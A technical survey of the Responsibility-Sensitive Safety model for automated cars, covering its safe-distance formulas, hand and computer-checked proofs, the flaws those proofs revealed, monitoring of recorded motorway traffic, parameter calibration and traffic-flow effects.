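# Proofs and tests of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model for automated driving

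## The RSS rules and what they promise

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for automated cars. It specifies how much distance a car must keep from other road users and how it must react when the gap becomes too small. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published the model in 2017. Mobileye makes cameras and software for driver assistance and was then owned by the chip manufacturer Intel.

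Shashua, then Mobileye's chief executive, presented RSS at a conference in Seoul in October 2017. In its announcement, Intel described a formula to ensure that a self-driving car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Shashua also asked the industry and policymakers to agree on standards of fault for the collisions that would inevitably occur. A month later, in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) argued that a formal model was necessary because without one companies could only compare how many sensors their cars carried and how many miles they had tested, and neither number guarantees safety.

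No model can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, repeats a standard example: other vehicles surround a car and close in on it, and nothing the car does can prevent a collision. (Ichiro Hasuo is a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. He worked with Japanese public funding, and his paper rebuilds the theory from outside Mobileye.) A guarantee therefore needs assumptions about what everyone else on the road will do. The Mobileye authors took theirs from five principles of careful driving:

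1. *Don't hit the car in front of you.* The following car keeps a gap from which it can still stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly.
2. *Don't cut in recklessly.* A car needs a safe distance to the side as well as to the front.
3. *Right of way is given, not taken.* A green light does not entitle a car to drive into a vehicle that is still blocking the junction.
4. *Be cautious in areas with limited visibility.* The example Mobileye gives is a crowded school drop-off zone, where children may not realise that drivers cannot see them.
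5. *If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.* A car may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It may not choose a second, milder collision as the way out, because, as Shashua puts it, a judgement of severity could overlook a baby in the back seat.

### The safe distance

The first principle has the simplest mathematics. Take two cars in one lane, one behind the other. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, call the gap between them safe if the rear car can still stop in time in a specific worst case. In that case the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates for the whole of its response time, and only then brakes, no harder than it must. Hasuo gives the condition as a single inequality, which is easier to read once its three distances have names:

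$$x_f - x_r > \max\left(0,\; d_{\text{response}} + d_{\text{rear}} - d_{\text{front}}\right)$$

The positions $x_f$ and $x_r$ and the speeds $v_f$ and $v_r$ belong to the front and the rear car, and they change from moment to moment. (Hasuo ignores the lengths of the cars.) The three distances depend on those speeds and on four RSS parameters, which somebody has to choose beforehand in the light of traffic law, local custom and the vehicles themselves:

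- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car begins to brake.
- $a_{\max}$ is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that delay.
- $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ is the braking that the rear car must then achieve at the least. Hasuo describes the same number as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
- $a_{\text{brake,max}}$ is the hardest emergency braking of the front car.

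The first distance is the one that the rear car covers during its response time:

$$d_{\text{response}} = \rho v_r + \frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2}$$

By the end of that time the rear car has reached a higher speed, $v_\rho = v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. The second distance is what it needs to brake to a halt from there:

$$d_{\text{rear}} = \frac{v_\rho^2}{2a_{\text{brake,min}}}$$

The third is the braking distance of the front car:

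$$d_{\text{front}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,max}}}$$

The front car's braking distance reduces the gap the rear car needs, because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes. If the front car is much faster, the calculated minimum gap can be negative, and then any gap is safe.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Hasuo quotes example values from an earlier calibration study: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². The table gives the safe distance for these values, and again for a response time of 2 s.

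| | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the response time | 9.09 m | 64.00 m |
| Plus the rear car's braking distance | 117.05 m | 144.50 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Safe distance | about 69.9 m | about 152.3 m |

The slower response lengthens the safe distance in two ways. The car travels 55 m further before its brakes come on, and it then needs another 27 m to stop because it brakes from 34 m/s instead of 30.6. The braking limits matter just as much. If the rear car's guaranteed braking were 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance at the shorter response time would drop from 69.9 m to about 30.9 m. The two-second rule that human drivers learn gives 60 m at this speed. How a car will drive therefore depends mostly on the parameters put into the formula, and measurements are needed to find which values fit real traffic.

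The formula does add an allowance for the front car braking suddenly. Automatic emergency braking, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it, normally comes on when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls to a second or two. If the rear car drives at 10 m/s and the front car at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold will do nothing until the gap has shrunk to 2 cm, although the front car might brake at any moment. With Hasuo's example values, the RSS distance for the same two cars is about 10.9 m.

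### Dangerous situations and the proper response

Two cars can only collide if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, using similar logic. The sideways gap is safe if a small margin would remain after both cars accelerated sideways towards each other for the response time and then braked until neither was moving sideways. The definition also allows for slight weaving, since no car holds a perfectly straight line.

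A situation is *dangerous* when the lengthwise and sideways gaps between two cars are both below their safe distances. Cars side by side on a motorway have almost no lengthwise gap, but they are not in danger as long as the sideways gap is safe. Cars in the same lane depend on the lengthwise gap alone.

Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a *proper response*, which depends on which gap became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at a rate of at least $a_{\text{brake,min}}$, and continue until it regains a safe distance or stops. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{brake,max}}$. If it was the sideways gap, the cars must stop drifting towards each other, but they need not slow down. If another driver fails to respond, a car must also try to evade, provided that the manoeuvre breaks none of its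 duties towards anyone else.

In their 2018 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues loosened this scheme's braking rule by showing that the definitions work for any agreed braking pattern, including one that starts gently and grows stronger. They wanted to put RSS into ordinary cars, where sudden hard braking could itself cause an accident.

Priority and blocked views need further assumptions. For example, a car leaving a car park between buildings cannot see the traffic on the street. If it had to allow for a hidden car at any speed, it could never pull out. The 2017 paper lets it assume that hidden cars keep to a reasonable speed limit. The car must still creep forward slowly enough to be safe against any hidden car within that limit. Areas without lanes need a different definition, based on the paths each vehicle might take.

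### A condition for now and a reaction for later

Hasuo formalizes an RSS rule as a pair, consisting of a condition and a proper response, for one driving scenario. The condition may mention only present quantities, such as positions and speeds, so that a car can check it instantly. The response is a way of driving, usually until the car has stopped. A pair is acceptable if carrying out the response whenever the condition holds leads to no collision. Hasuo also requires responsibility, meaning that the response must respect the five principles, because other cars plan on the assumption that it will.

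The pairing is attractive because a car only has to check that its escape route is still open, rather than simulate every chain of events that might follow from a lane change.

For one car following another, Hasuo proves the claim by hand in about a page, along the lines of the original argument. He assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at the maximum for the full response time and the front car brakes at its maximum throughout. The gap grows while the rear car is slower than the front car and shrinks while it is faster. Because the front car brakes harder, the rear car can change from slower to faster but never back. That leaves four possible patterns of speeds over time. In all four, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so it is enough to check those two moments. At the start, the gap only has to be greater than zero. When the rear car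 stops, its stopping distance must be less than the gap plus the front car's stopping distance, and rearranging that inequality gives the sum of distances in the formula. The proof depends on the assumption that $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ is smaller than $a_{\text{brake,max}}$.

A second, shorter theorem extends the result to a whole drive. The drive contains no collision if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. Covering every moment means writing and proving a rule for each scenario the car may meet, and Hasuo calls the number of scenarios huge. It is also hard to prove that a modern driving system, with its machine-learned parts, obeys any rule at all. To get around both problems, he recommends the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives the car as long as an RSS condition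 holds. When the last condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The proof then has to cover only the simple controller and the switch. In scenarios without a rule, the complex controller drives on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

RSS makes two promises, which publicity about it has not always distinguished. The first is that no collision occurs if all cars start from a situation that is not dangerous, all follow the rules from then on, and the parameters bound how they actually move. The second is that a car that follows the rules may still be in a crash if other drivers don't, but it is not to blame under the RSS definitions.

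The condition about parameters is easy to underrate. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of just over 69.9 m. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 50 m instead of 56.25 m, and in the worst case the rear car hits it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Because the front car exceeded that limit, it is to blame under RSS. If the limit had been set at 9, the rear car would have been following too closely. Blame therefore depends on the chosen parameters, which is one reason Shashua wanted regulators to help set the standard.

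The model does not cover some events. Hasuo's example is a comet that strikes the front car and stops it instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs and acts of god. They think it reasonable to assume that such failures affect fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, and conclude that universal compliance would eliminate at least 99% of accidents. They did not measure this figure, which follows from their assumption. The second promise can also fail when a car's view is blocked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be nobody clearly responsible if a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle and the car behind, unable to see the obstacle, runs into the stopped vehicle.

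Early critics suspected that RSS was mainly meant to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua replied that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as avoiding blame, and pointed to the duty to evade. He also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS and common sense would blame different parties. He wrote that Mobileye had found none in 37 crash scenarios from the US road safety agency, which cover 99.4% of about six million crashes. Mobileye judged these cases itself, and it assessed who was at fault, not how many of the crashes RSS would have prevented.

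Logic alone determines whether the theorem is true. Hasuo's proof for two cars in a lane is short enough to check by eye, but he warns that hand proofs for complicated scenarios are prone to human error, and later work such as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used computers instead. A proof cannot show that the assumptions hold on real roads, which requires empirical evidence. Drivers may brake harder than the model allows, and sensors may measure a distance incorrectly.

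Proving that RSS prevents collisions does not show that a car obeying it can drive usefully, since a rule that kept every car parked would prevent collisions too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness an explicit goal, by which they meant agile driving that does not block traffic. Hasuo notes that RSS rules can sacrifice comfort, progress and fuel economy, and looks for more permissive ones. In the worked example, the proof holds for both the 69.9 m gap and the 152.3 m gap, but on a busy motorway other drivers will move into a space of 152 m, and the car behind will have to brake each time to reopen it.

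## Proofs checked by computer and the gaps they exposed

Checking RSS with a theorem prover requires writing its rules out exactly, whereas a proof on paper can convince readers even if a definition is slightly vague. Writing the rules out exactly revealed problems before anyone reached a proof.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road, none of them in reverse gear. The group worked at the University of Pennsylvania, without a co-author from Mobileye. They then set five problems for automatic verification software:

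- *Safety.* If no situation is dangerous at the start and every car follows the rules, can two cars ever collide?
- *Robust safety.* Does the answer survive small changes in where the cars are?
- *Liveness.* Is it possible to follow the rules at all?
- *Robust liveness.* Is it still possible for cars that stray a little from the ideal path?
- *Responsibility.* Does every collision have at least one culprit?

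Roohi and colleagues call their liveness problems a bare minimum, because a rule that let only one car move at a time could pass them.

The responsibility problem concerns the second guarantee of RSS, that a car which follows the rules is never to blame for a crash. This follows directly from the definitions, because being responsible for a crash means having broken the rules after the situation became dangerous. Whether someone is responsible for every crash is a harder question. If not, two cars could collide with neither at fault, which would be a gap in the rules.

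The group examined nine model checkers, programs that explore the possible states of a system without human guidance, and none could express these problems. Each lacked several necessary features, and all nine lacked a way to describe delays in the cars' motion and control and a way to state robustness. Setting every delay to zero would not have been enough, because the proper response depends on when the danger began, and so on the past. Roohi and colleagues thought their definitions were precise enough for a theorem prover, where a person guides the proof and the machine checks it. The later work used theorem provers.

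### Old measurements and stopped cars

Roohi and colleagues' most serious objection concerns the response time ρ, which RSS allows a car between the start of danger and the start of braking. According to them, the 2017 Mobileye paper treats all of ρ as time for reacting. It assumes that every car knows the others' exact positions and speeds at every instant, and therefore notices danger the moment it begins. Real measurements reach the controller late, and they argued that cars using old values in the formula will crash. They called this argument informal and gave no numbers.

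In an example using the values from the previous section, two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 69.9 m, the safe distance for a response time of 0.3 s. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car's data are 0.3 s old, so in the worst case it accelerates for 0.3 s before it detects the danger and for another 0.3 s before it brakes. It would have needed a gap of 83.8 m to stop in time, so it hits the front car.

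If all the data are equally old, making ρ cover the age of the data as well as the reaction time repairs the formula. With ρ set to 0.6 s, it gives 83.8 m and the original theorem applies again. Roohi and colleagues instead modelled a car that observes itself and each of the others with separate delays that can vary over time, so the car may combine its own present speed with another car's earlier speed. They did not know how to correct the formula for this case, and asked whether a minimum distance would always exist without a speed limit in the rules.

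Roohi and colleagues also objected to the rules for what happens after braking. As they read the 2017 paper, a rear car that has stopped in a dangerous situation may never drive forward again, and a front car that has stopped may drive on but may never slow down afterwards. They thought neither prohibition made sense on a real road and left both out of their own version. The fault is more in the drafting than in the idea, because no car is stranded if the duty to brake ends once the gap is safe again. Another error was a limit on the rear car's acceleration at the last instant before the danger begins, which a car could obey only if it knew in advance when the danger would begin.

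### The rules as a control loop

In 2023 Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch of Carnegie Mellon University, working with US public funding, put the lengthwise rules through a theorem prover in *Slow Down, Move Over*. Their prover, KeYmaera X, handles systems in which a computer makes decisions at certain moments while something physical moves continuously in between. They wrote RSS as a loop for two cars in one lane:

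1. Compare the gap with the safe distance.
2. If the gap is large enough, let both cars drive freely, at any acceleration between $a_{\max}$ and full braking.
3. If it is too small, apply the proper response. A car that has already stopped may stay put.
4. Let the cars move for some time, but no longer than ρ, and go back to the first step.

When the gap equals the safe distance, either branch can run. The theorem is that the rear car never gets past the front car, however many times the loop runs and whatever the cars do within their limits. The proof leaves the RSS parameters as symbols, so it covers all their permitted values.

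Nobody can check infinitely many rounds one by one. The proof instead rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no round of the loop can make false. Written in the notation of the previous section, it is

$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\text{brake,min}}} \le x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,max}}}$$

together with the plain requirement that the rear car is behind. The left side is the point where the rear car would come to rest if it braked from now on at the required minimum. The right side is where the front car would come to rest if it braked as hard as the rules permit. As long as the first point is not beyond the second, the rear car still has a way out.

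Each branch of the loop preserves the invariant. During a proper response, the rear car brakes at least as hard as the rate used for it in the formula, so its stopping point cannot move forward. The front car brakes no harder than the rate used for it, so its stopping point cannot move back. In free driving, the rear car may accelerate for the whole of ρ, and the safe distance includes extra length to allow for this. At 30 m/s, with Hasuo's values and a response time of 0.3 s, the invariant requires a gap of 56.25 m. The safe distance is 69.9 m, and the difference of about 13.6 m is the most the rear car can use up in one round.

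The prover finished the braking branch automatically. The formulas for free driving were too complicated for it to decide in reasonable time, although a general procedure can in principle decide such statements about real numbers. Strauss and Mitsch had to break these formulas into smaller lemmas by hand.

They proved a similar theorem for two cars approaching each other in the same lane, for instance on a narrow road. Both cars must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of the distances they cover while responding and braking. With the same example values, two cars at 10 m/s need about 34 m between them. The paper lists a separate braking limit for a car driving in the correct direction, but the theorem uses the same limit for both cars.

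Two further theorems by Strauss and Mitsch show that the safe distances are the minimum needed. If the initial gap is reduced by any amount, the cars can collide when they behave as badly as possible for the time ρ and then apply the proper response until both have stopped.

The prover checked the file it was given, but the typeset paper contains some slips. The printed formula for the safe distance omits a ρ² that appears in Hasuo's formula. As printed, the theorem would be false for response times above one second, so the prover cannot have accepted it in that form. The printed limit on the front car's braking also lacks a minus sign, although the surrounding text describes the rule correctly.

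### From the proof to a running program

The loop leaves almost everything open, including how hard the cars accelerate and how long each round lasts, but a real controller has to decide. Strauss and Mitsch therefore wrote a fixed controller in which, during free driving, the rear car always accelerates fully and the front car always brakes fully. They proved that the loop permits everything this controller does, so the safety theorem also applies to the controller. They then translated such controllers into Python. The proof that the translation preserves safety was done by hand and treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

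They also derived a monitor from the model. It compares two successive states of a drive and reports whether any permitted step leads from one to the other. In one simulated test, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when a proper response could still have prevented the crash. A collision without an earlier alarm would point to a fault in the model itself.

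This model resolves the complaint about stopped cars, because the loop checks the gap again in every round and a car that has halted may drive on once there is room. It does not resolve the delay objection. Although a car in the loop may check the road only every ρ seconds, each check returns the true state of the road and the car acts on it at once. The responsibility problem also remains, because the model does not represent blame.

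Strauss and Mitsch also left the sideways rules to future research. The lengthwise proofs rely on a car having to stop before it can reverse, but sideways motion can change direction without a pause.

### A second proof, and a shorter distance

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff proved a version for sideways motion using Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step with a small logical core. They worked at French research institutes, funded by the French government and by industrial partners they do not name, and first published their formal development as a report in October 2021.

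In their model each car is a separate process. Another process, which they call a demon, picks a time interval of any length below ρ. Each car then chooses an acceleration that its driving strategy permits and holds it for that interval, and the cars reach a new common state. The theorem covers every sequence of states that can arise this way. Its invariant is that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two braking distances. Strauss and Mitsch used nearly the same condition, though they worked with different software.

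Crisafulli and colleagues consider the Mobileye paper a milestone, but they found its hand proof faulty. They say it argues that if the rear car brakes while the front car accelerates, and the front car is ahead at the beginning and end of an interval, no collision can occur during that interval. This misses collisions in which a fast rear car passes through the front car's position early in the interval, then falls behind again as it slows and the front car speeds up. The same gap appears when both cars brake. The conclusion is still true, and the Isabelle version proves it with a different argument in about 700 lines. Hasuo's hand proof, which works through the worst case, does not have this gap.

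Extending the theorem from two cars to any number took only about 100 more lines, so the Mobileye researchers were right to call that step straightforward. They were wrong about the sideways case, where the proof needed 64 case distinctions, mainly because cars can drift in either direction. The sideways proof covers a row of cars side by side, and two imaginary cars at the ends of the row can represent the edges of the road.

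The French group also proved that a shorter distance is safe. Ordinary RSS allows for acceleration at $a_{\max}$, although the rear car knows what acceleration it is about to use. In the variant called RSS+, it puts that value into the formula in place of $a_{\max}$, and it may choose any acceleration whose own safe distance fits into the gap. If none fits, it must brake at $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ or harder. This does not contradict the minimality theorem in *Slow Down, Move Over*, which applies to cars that remain free to accelerate fully until the next decision. The gain depends heavily on the response time, as figures from Crisafulli and colleagues show for two cars at equal speed:

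| Speed | Response time | RSS | RSS+ without acceleration | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 33 m | 22 m | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.03 s | 9 m | 8 m | 28 m |
| 110 km/h | 1 s | 90 m | 69 m | 61 m |
| 110 km/h | 0.03 s | 40 m | 39 m | 61 m |

The group treats a response time of 1 s as typical of a human driver and 0.03 s as typical of an automated system. The figure for automated systems is a tenth of the response time in Hasuo's example. If it is realistic, RSS+ saves an automated car about a metre. RSS+ would still make the ride smoother, because a car near the limit can ease off early instead of switching back and forth between accelerating and braking, as it may under the ordinary rule.

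Crisafulli and colleagues also used the case distinctions in the main proof to plan road tests. They reasoned that a real controller is worth testing separately in each case where the proof needed a separate argument. This gave four classes of test, in all of which the gap is below the safe distance but braking still prevents a crash. For a response time of 0.03 s, the range of such gaps is less than 2 m wide at 110 km/h.

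The delay objection also applies here. Crisafulli and colleagues define ρ broadly enough to include the time for capturing and processing data, but the cars in their model have exact data on the state of the road whenever they select an acceleration. They list perfect sensors as an assumption and call it unrealistic. Their lengthwise and sideways theorems are also separate. A proof of the full rule, which combines the two gaps, would need cars that move in two dimensions, and the group was still working on that.

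### Manoeuvres that have to arrive somewhere

A proper response in one lane usually ends with the car stopped, and often it doesn't matter where. But a car whose automated system has reached the limits of what it can handle should pull over and stop in a suitable place, not in the middle of a motorway lane. Hasuo and several colleagues developed an extension called Goal-Aware RSS for such cases. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) summarises the extension and builds on it. Hasuo is a co-author of both works, and Japanese public grants paid for the 2023 study.

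The extension uses a program logic, a set of rules for deriving true statements about programs. Each statement has four parts:

$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S$$

Here α is a driving program, such as "brake at 4 m/s² until the car has stopped". The statement means that if condition A holds when the program starts, the program will finish with the goal B true, and the safety condition S will hold throughout. In RSS terms, A is the condition that a car has to check, α is the proper response, and S is the absence of a collision, while the goal B is new.

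Adding a goal changes the condition. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, treated as a point, must stop inside a bay 5 m long. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so it has to start braking when the near edge of the bay is between 45 and 50 m away. If it brakes sooner at the same rate, it is just as safe from a car ahead, but it stops short of the bay.

The logic also lets its users divide a long manoeuvre. If one program leads from A to B and a second leads from B to C, running them in sequence leads from A to C. In the group's case study, pulling over, a team can split the manoeuvre into shorter scenarios, derive a rule for each, and join the results, provided that each part ends in a state from which the next can begin. The proofs are formal in the sense that every step applies a stated rule of the logic, which does not imply that a proof assistant has checked them.

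Haydon and colleagues cite a report that the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at a junction even with an RSS software library in place as a safeguard. The library had applied essentially the rule for one car following another, which does not address crossing paths. The group instead studied a scenario in which a car turns right across the path of an oncoming vehicle, as happens in countries that drive on the left.

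Two vehicles that react to each other produce many combinations of behaviour, and people make mistakes when they list them by hand. Haydon and colleagues therefore describe each vehicle separately, as a diagram of driving modes, and use software to combine the diagrams. Equations describe the motion within each mode, and the vehicle switches modes as soon as a stated condition becomes true. The user supplies a proper response for the turning car, and an algorithm works out the condition under which that response is safe.

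Strauss and Mitsch followed the usual order of work, starting with a distance that Mobileye had proposed and proving it sufficient. Haydon and colleagues instead derived the distance rule from the calculation. In experiments, they found the resulting condition safe, as the theory requires, and not overly conservative. It holds for this junction and this response, and a car that turns in some other way needs a separate condition.

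## RSS compared with recorded and simulated traffic

Other researchers studied recorded traffic to see whether drivers keep the safe distance and what they do once they have lost it. Some counted every case in which a car was closer than the safe distance as a violation of RSS. RSS does not forbid that in itself, because another driver may have cut in ahead of the car. The car breaks the rules only if it then fails to make the proper response, and others counted these failures instead.

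Checking distances alone can flag a very large number of vehicle pairs. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) searched highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and found 99,656 pairs of vehicles whose lengthwise and sideways gaps were both too small at some moment. The group had Japanese public funding and included Hasuo and two engineers from Mitsubishi Electric.

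They chose RSS parameters that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 m and their version of the formula gives about 48 m. For cars in one lane, their count is therefore close to a count of drivers who break the rule of thumb. It is a number of pairs, not a rate, since one car in dense traffic can belong to several pairs.

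The group wanted to sort these moments into the types of disturbance listed in ISO 34502, a standard for test scenarios. A relaxed version of their definitions matched over 96% of the recordings in which danger arose. But those recordings were selected using the RSS distance, so the result does not show that the vehicles were in danger by any other measure.

### The rules in temporal logic

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, counted failures to respond. They worked at Arizona State University with a US public grant and a gift from Intel. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A program can check an STL formula against a recorded drive, sample by sample. In condensed form, their lengthwise rule is

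$$\Box\big((S \wedge \bigcirc \neg S) \rightarrow \bigcirc P\big)$$

Here $S$ means that the lengthwise gap is safe, $P$ is the proper response, $\Box$ means "at every sample" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next sample". Whenever the gap is safe now and unsafe at the next sample, $P$ must hold from that next sample on. The proper response includes limiting the rear car's acceleration to $a_{\max}$ until the response time has passed. This formula covers a response from beginning to end, whereas the KeYmaera X monitor compares only two successive states of a drive.

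An STL monitor also returns a robustness value, which is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule. For a condition such as "brake at 4 m/s² or harder", the value is the measured braking minus 4 m/s².

The translation required decisions that the original definitions had left open. In continuous time, the lengthwise and sideways gaps almost never become unsafe at the same instant. In recordings with ten samples a second they often did, and the group then accepted either response. They also added a clause for pairs of cars that were already in danger at the first sample, because the formula above applies only when a safe gap becomes unsafe. They tested two rules for when a response ends. Under the strict rule, a lengthwise response ends only when the lengthwise gap recovers. Under the relaxed rule, which they thought more realistic, it ends when either gap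 recovers.

### A lane change that broke the rule

The group's worked example comes from a motorway recording of 43 cars. One car moves into another's lane about 20 m ahead, with both travelling at roughly 10 m/s. The assumed response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car must be able to brake at 4 m/s².

The sideways gap is too small throughout. The lengthwise gap is also too small at first, but it becomes safe for an instant at 5.4 s and again at 5.7 s. After 5.8 s it is unsafe again, so the rear driver has about half a second to start braking at 4 m/s². The driver never brakes that hard. The monitor returned a robustness of −7.00 and traced it to the braking condition at 6.4 s. If that value is in m/s², it would mean the driver was accelerating at 3 m/s² when the rule required braking at 4 m/s².

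The violation depended on those brief recoveries. If the gap had stayed slightly too small throughout, the formula would never have applied, even though the driver would have behaved the same way and been no safer. Only the extra clause for pairs that start in danger covers such a case.

### How often drivers broke the rules

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the monitor on 29 motorway recordings, comparing each car with about nine neighbours on average. Under the strict version, 722 cases broke the rules, or 5.9% of those monitored. Another 780 pairs began in danger, and including them raises the share to 12.3%. Under the relaxed version, the combined share was about 11.4%.

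About two thirds of the first 722 violations were of the sideways rule, mostly because a car accelerated sideways at more than 3 m/s², a hard swerve for a motorway. The group calculated accelerations from samples a tenth of a second apart, so some of these swerves may be measurement noise.

The group concluded that drivers do not often break the RSS rules, which is true of pairs of cars but less so of individual cars. The recordings contain about 48 cars each, or roughly 1,390 in all. The 1,502 violations therefore come to slightly more than one per car, and each car appears for only 6.8 s on average.

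The conclusion also depends on the parameters, as the group showed by varying them in one recording of busy traffic. The table gives the number of violations for each setting.

| Acceleration / required rear braking / hardest front braking (m/s²) | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 / 6 / 5 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| 5.5 / 4 / 10 (the main study) | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| 8.25 / 2 / 15 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

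With the main study's limits, raising the response time from 0.5 to 2 s triples the number of violations. The longer response time increases the safe distance, so many more pairs count as dangerous from the first sample, and these pairs account for most of the new violations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes fast reactions. The recorded drivers were human, and Crisafulli and colleagues treat 1 s as a typical human response time, which is twice the value in the main study.

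The lowest count, 20, should be set aside because its settings contradict Hasuo's proof, which assumes that the front car's braking limit is higher than the rear car's. In that row, the rear car must brake at 6 m/s², while the front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s². With these values and a response time of 0.3 s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero for two cars at 108 km/h. A monitor with these settings finds few violations because it counts even bumper-to-bumper driving as safe.

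### Choosing the parameters

Hekmatnejad and colleagues cited the variation in these counts as a reason for regulators to set the parameter values. Intel describes its own values as "only suggestions and open for discussion" in its *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software library.

Researchers can calibrate the RSS parameters to match the way people drive or to meet a safety goal. Matching human driving is easier, because ordinary recordings contain plenty of normal driving and very few near-crashes. Researchers at Tongji University therefore tested normal and safety-critical driving separately. Their paper, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021), evaluates the original RSS and a modified version on 5,923 normal and 223 safety-critical car-following cases, all from naturalistic driving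 data collected in Shanghai. *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, also uses naturalistic driving data to calibrate the car-following rules.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) treats calibration as an optimization problem. The method compares safe driving with safety-critical driving, so it does not need a large collection of crashes. Its evaluation used naturalistic driving data from Los Angeles.

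Parameters can also vary between vehicles. In *SafeCast*, Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that uses three seconds of observed traffic to predict where a vehicle will be up to five seconds later. Its inputs include RSS distances. They fixed the response time at 0.8 s on motorways but estimated the acceleration and braking limits from the vehicles' observed movements. They contrast this with the fixed thresholds in a 2021 analysis of German motorways by Naumann, Wirth and colleagues.

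The RSS input improved the predictions slightly. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the network that handles safe distances between vehicles, the typical error at five seconds rose 4.5%, from 2.89 to 3.02 m. That part also processes the vehicles' positions, so the RSS distances may account for only some of the increase.

These estimates improve predictions but are unsuitable for a safety guarantee. The theorem requires a bound on how hard the front car could brake, while three seconds of observation show only the braking that occurred in that time. A driver who has been cruising gently can still make an emergency stop, and a safe distance based on the earlier, gentler braking would then be too short.

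### Following distance and traffic flow

In 2018 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that RSS need not reduce the amount of traffic a road can carry. They compared it with lowering an urban speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens journeys by about two thirds. They reasoned that a system based on RSS would slow a car only when its driver was not being careful, but they offered no traffic measurements to support this.

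As a rough check, the table shows how many cars per hour could pass in one lane according to the formula, with parameters that different researchers have used. The calculation assumes that every car is 5 m long, drives at 100 km/h and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Parameters from | ρ | Required rear braking | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 s | 6 m/s² | 48 m | 1,880 |
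| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 61 m | 1,520 |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 92 m | 1,030 |
| Two-second rule, for comparison | | | 56 m | 1,650 |

Mobileye's claim holds for only some of these values. With the first set, RSS lets through more cars than the two-second rule, and shortening its response time to 0.3 s would raise the flow to about 2,700. With the third set, the flow under RSS is over a third lower than under the two-second rule. The higher flows depend on every car being able to brake at 6 m/s², which requires good tyre grip. The calculation leaves out lane changes and the waves of braking they cause.

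Researchers who worked with the model in detail found it too cautious. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) wrote that the long following distances under RSS make traffic less efficient, and proposed a change for adaptive cruise control. Three of the four authors also worked on the calibration study by Xu and colleagues. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), Tongji researchers again described RSS as overly conservative. They compared the original distance with a shorter one on the Shanghai data, aiming to make RSS less conservative without making it less safe.

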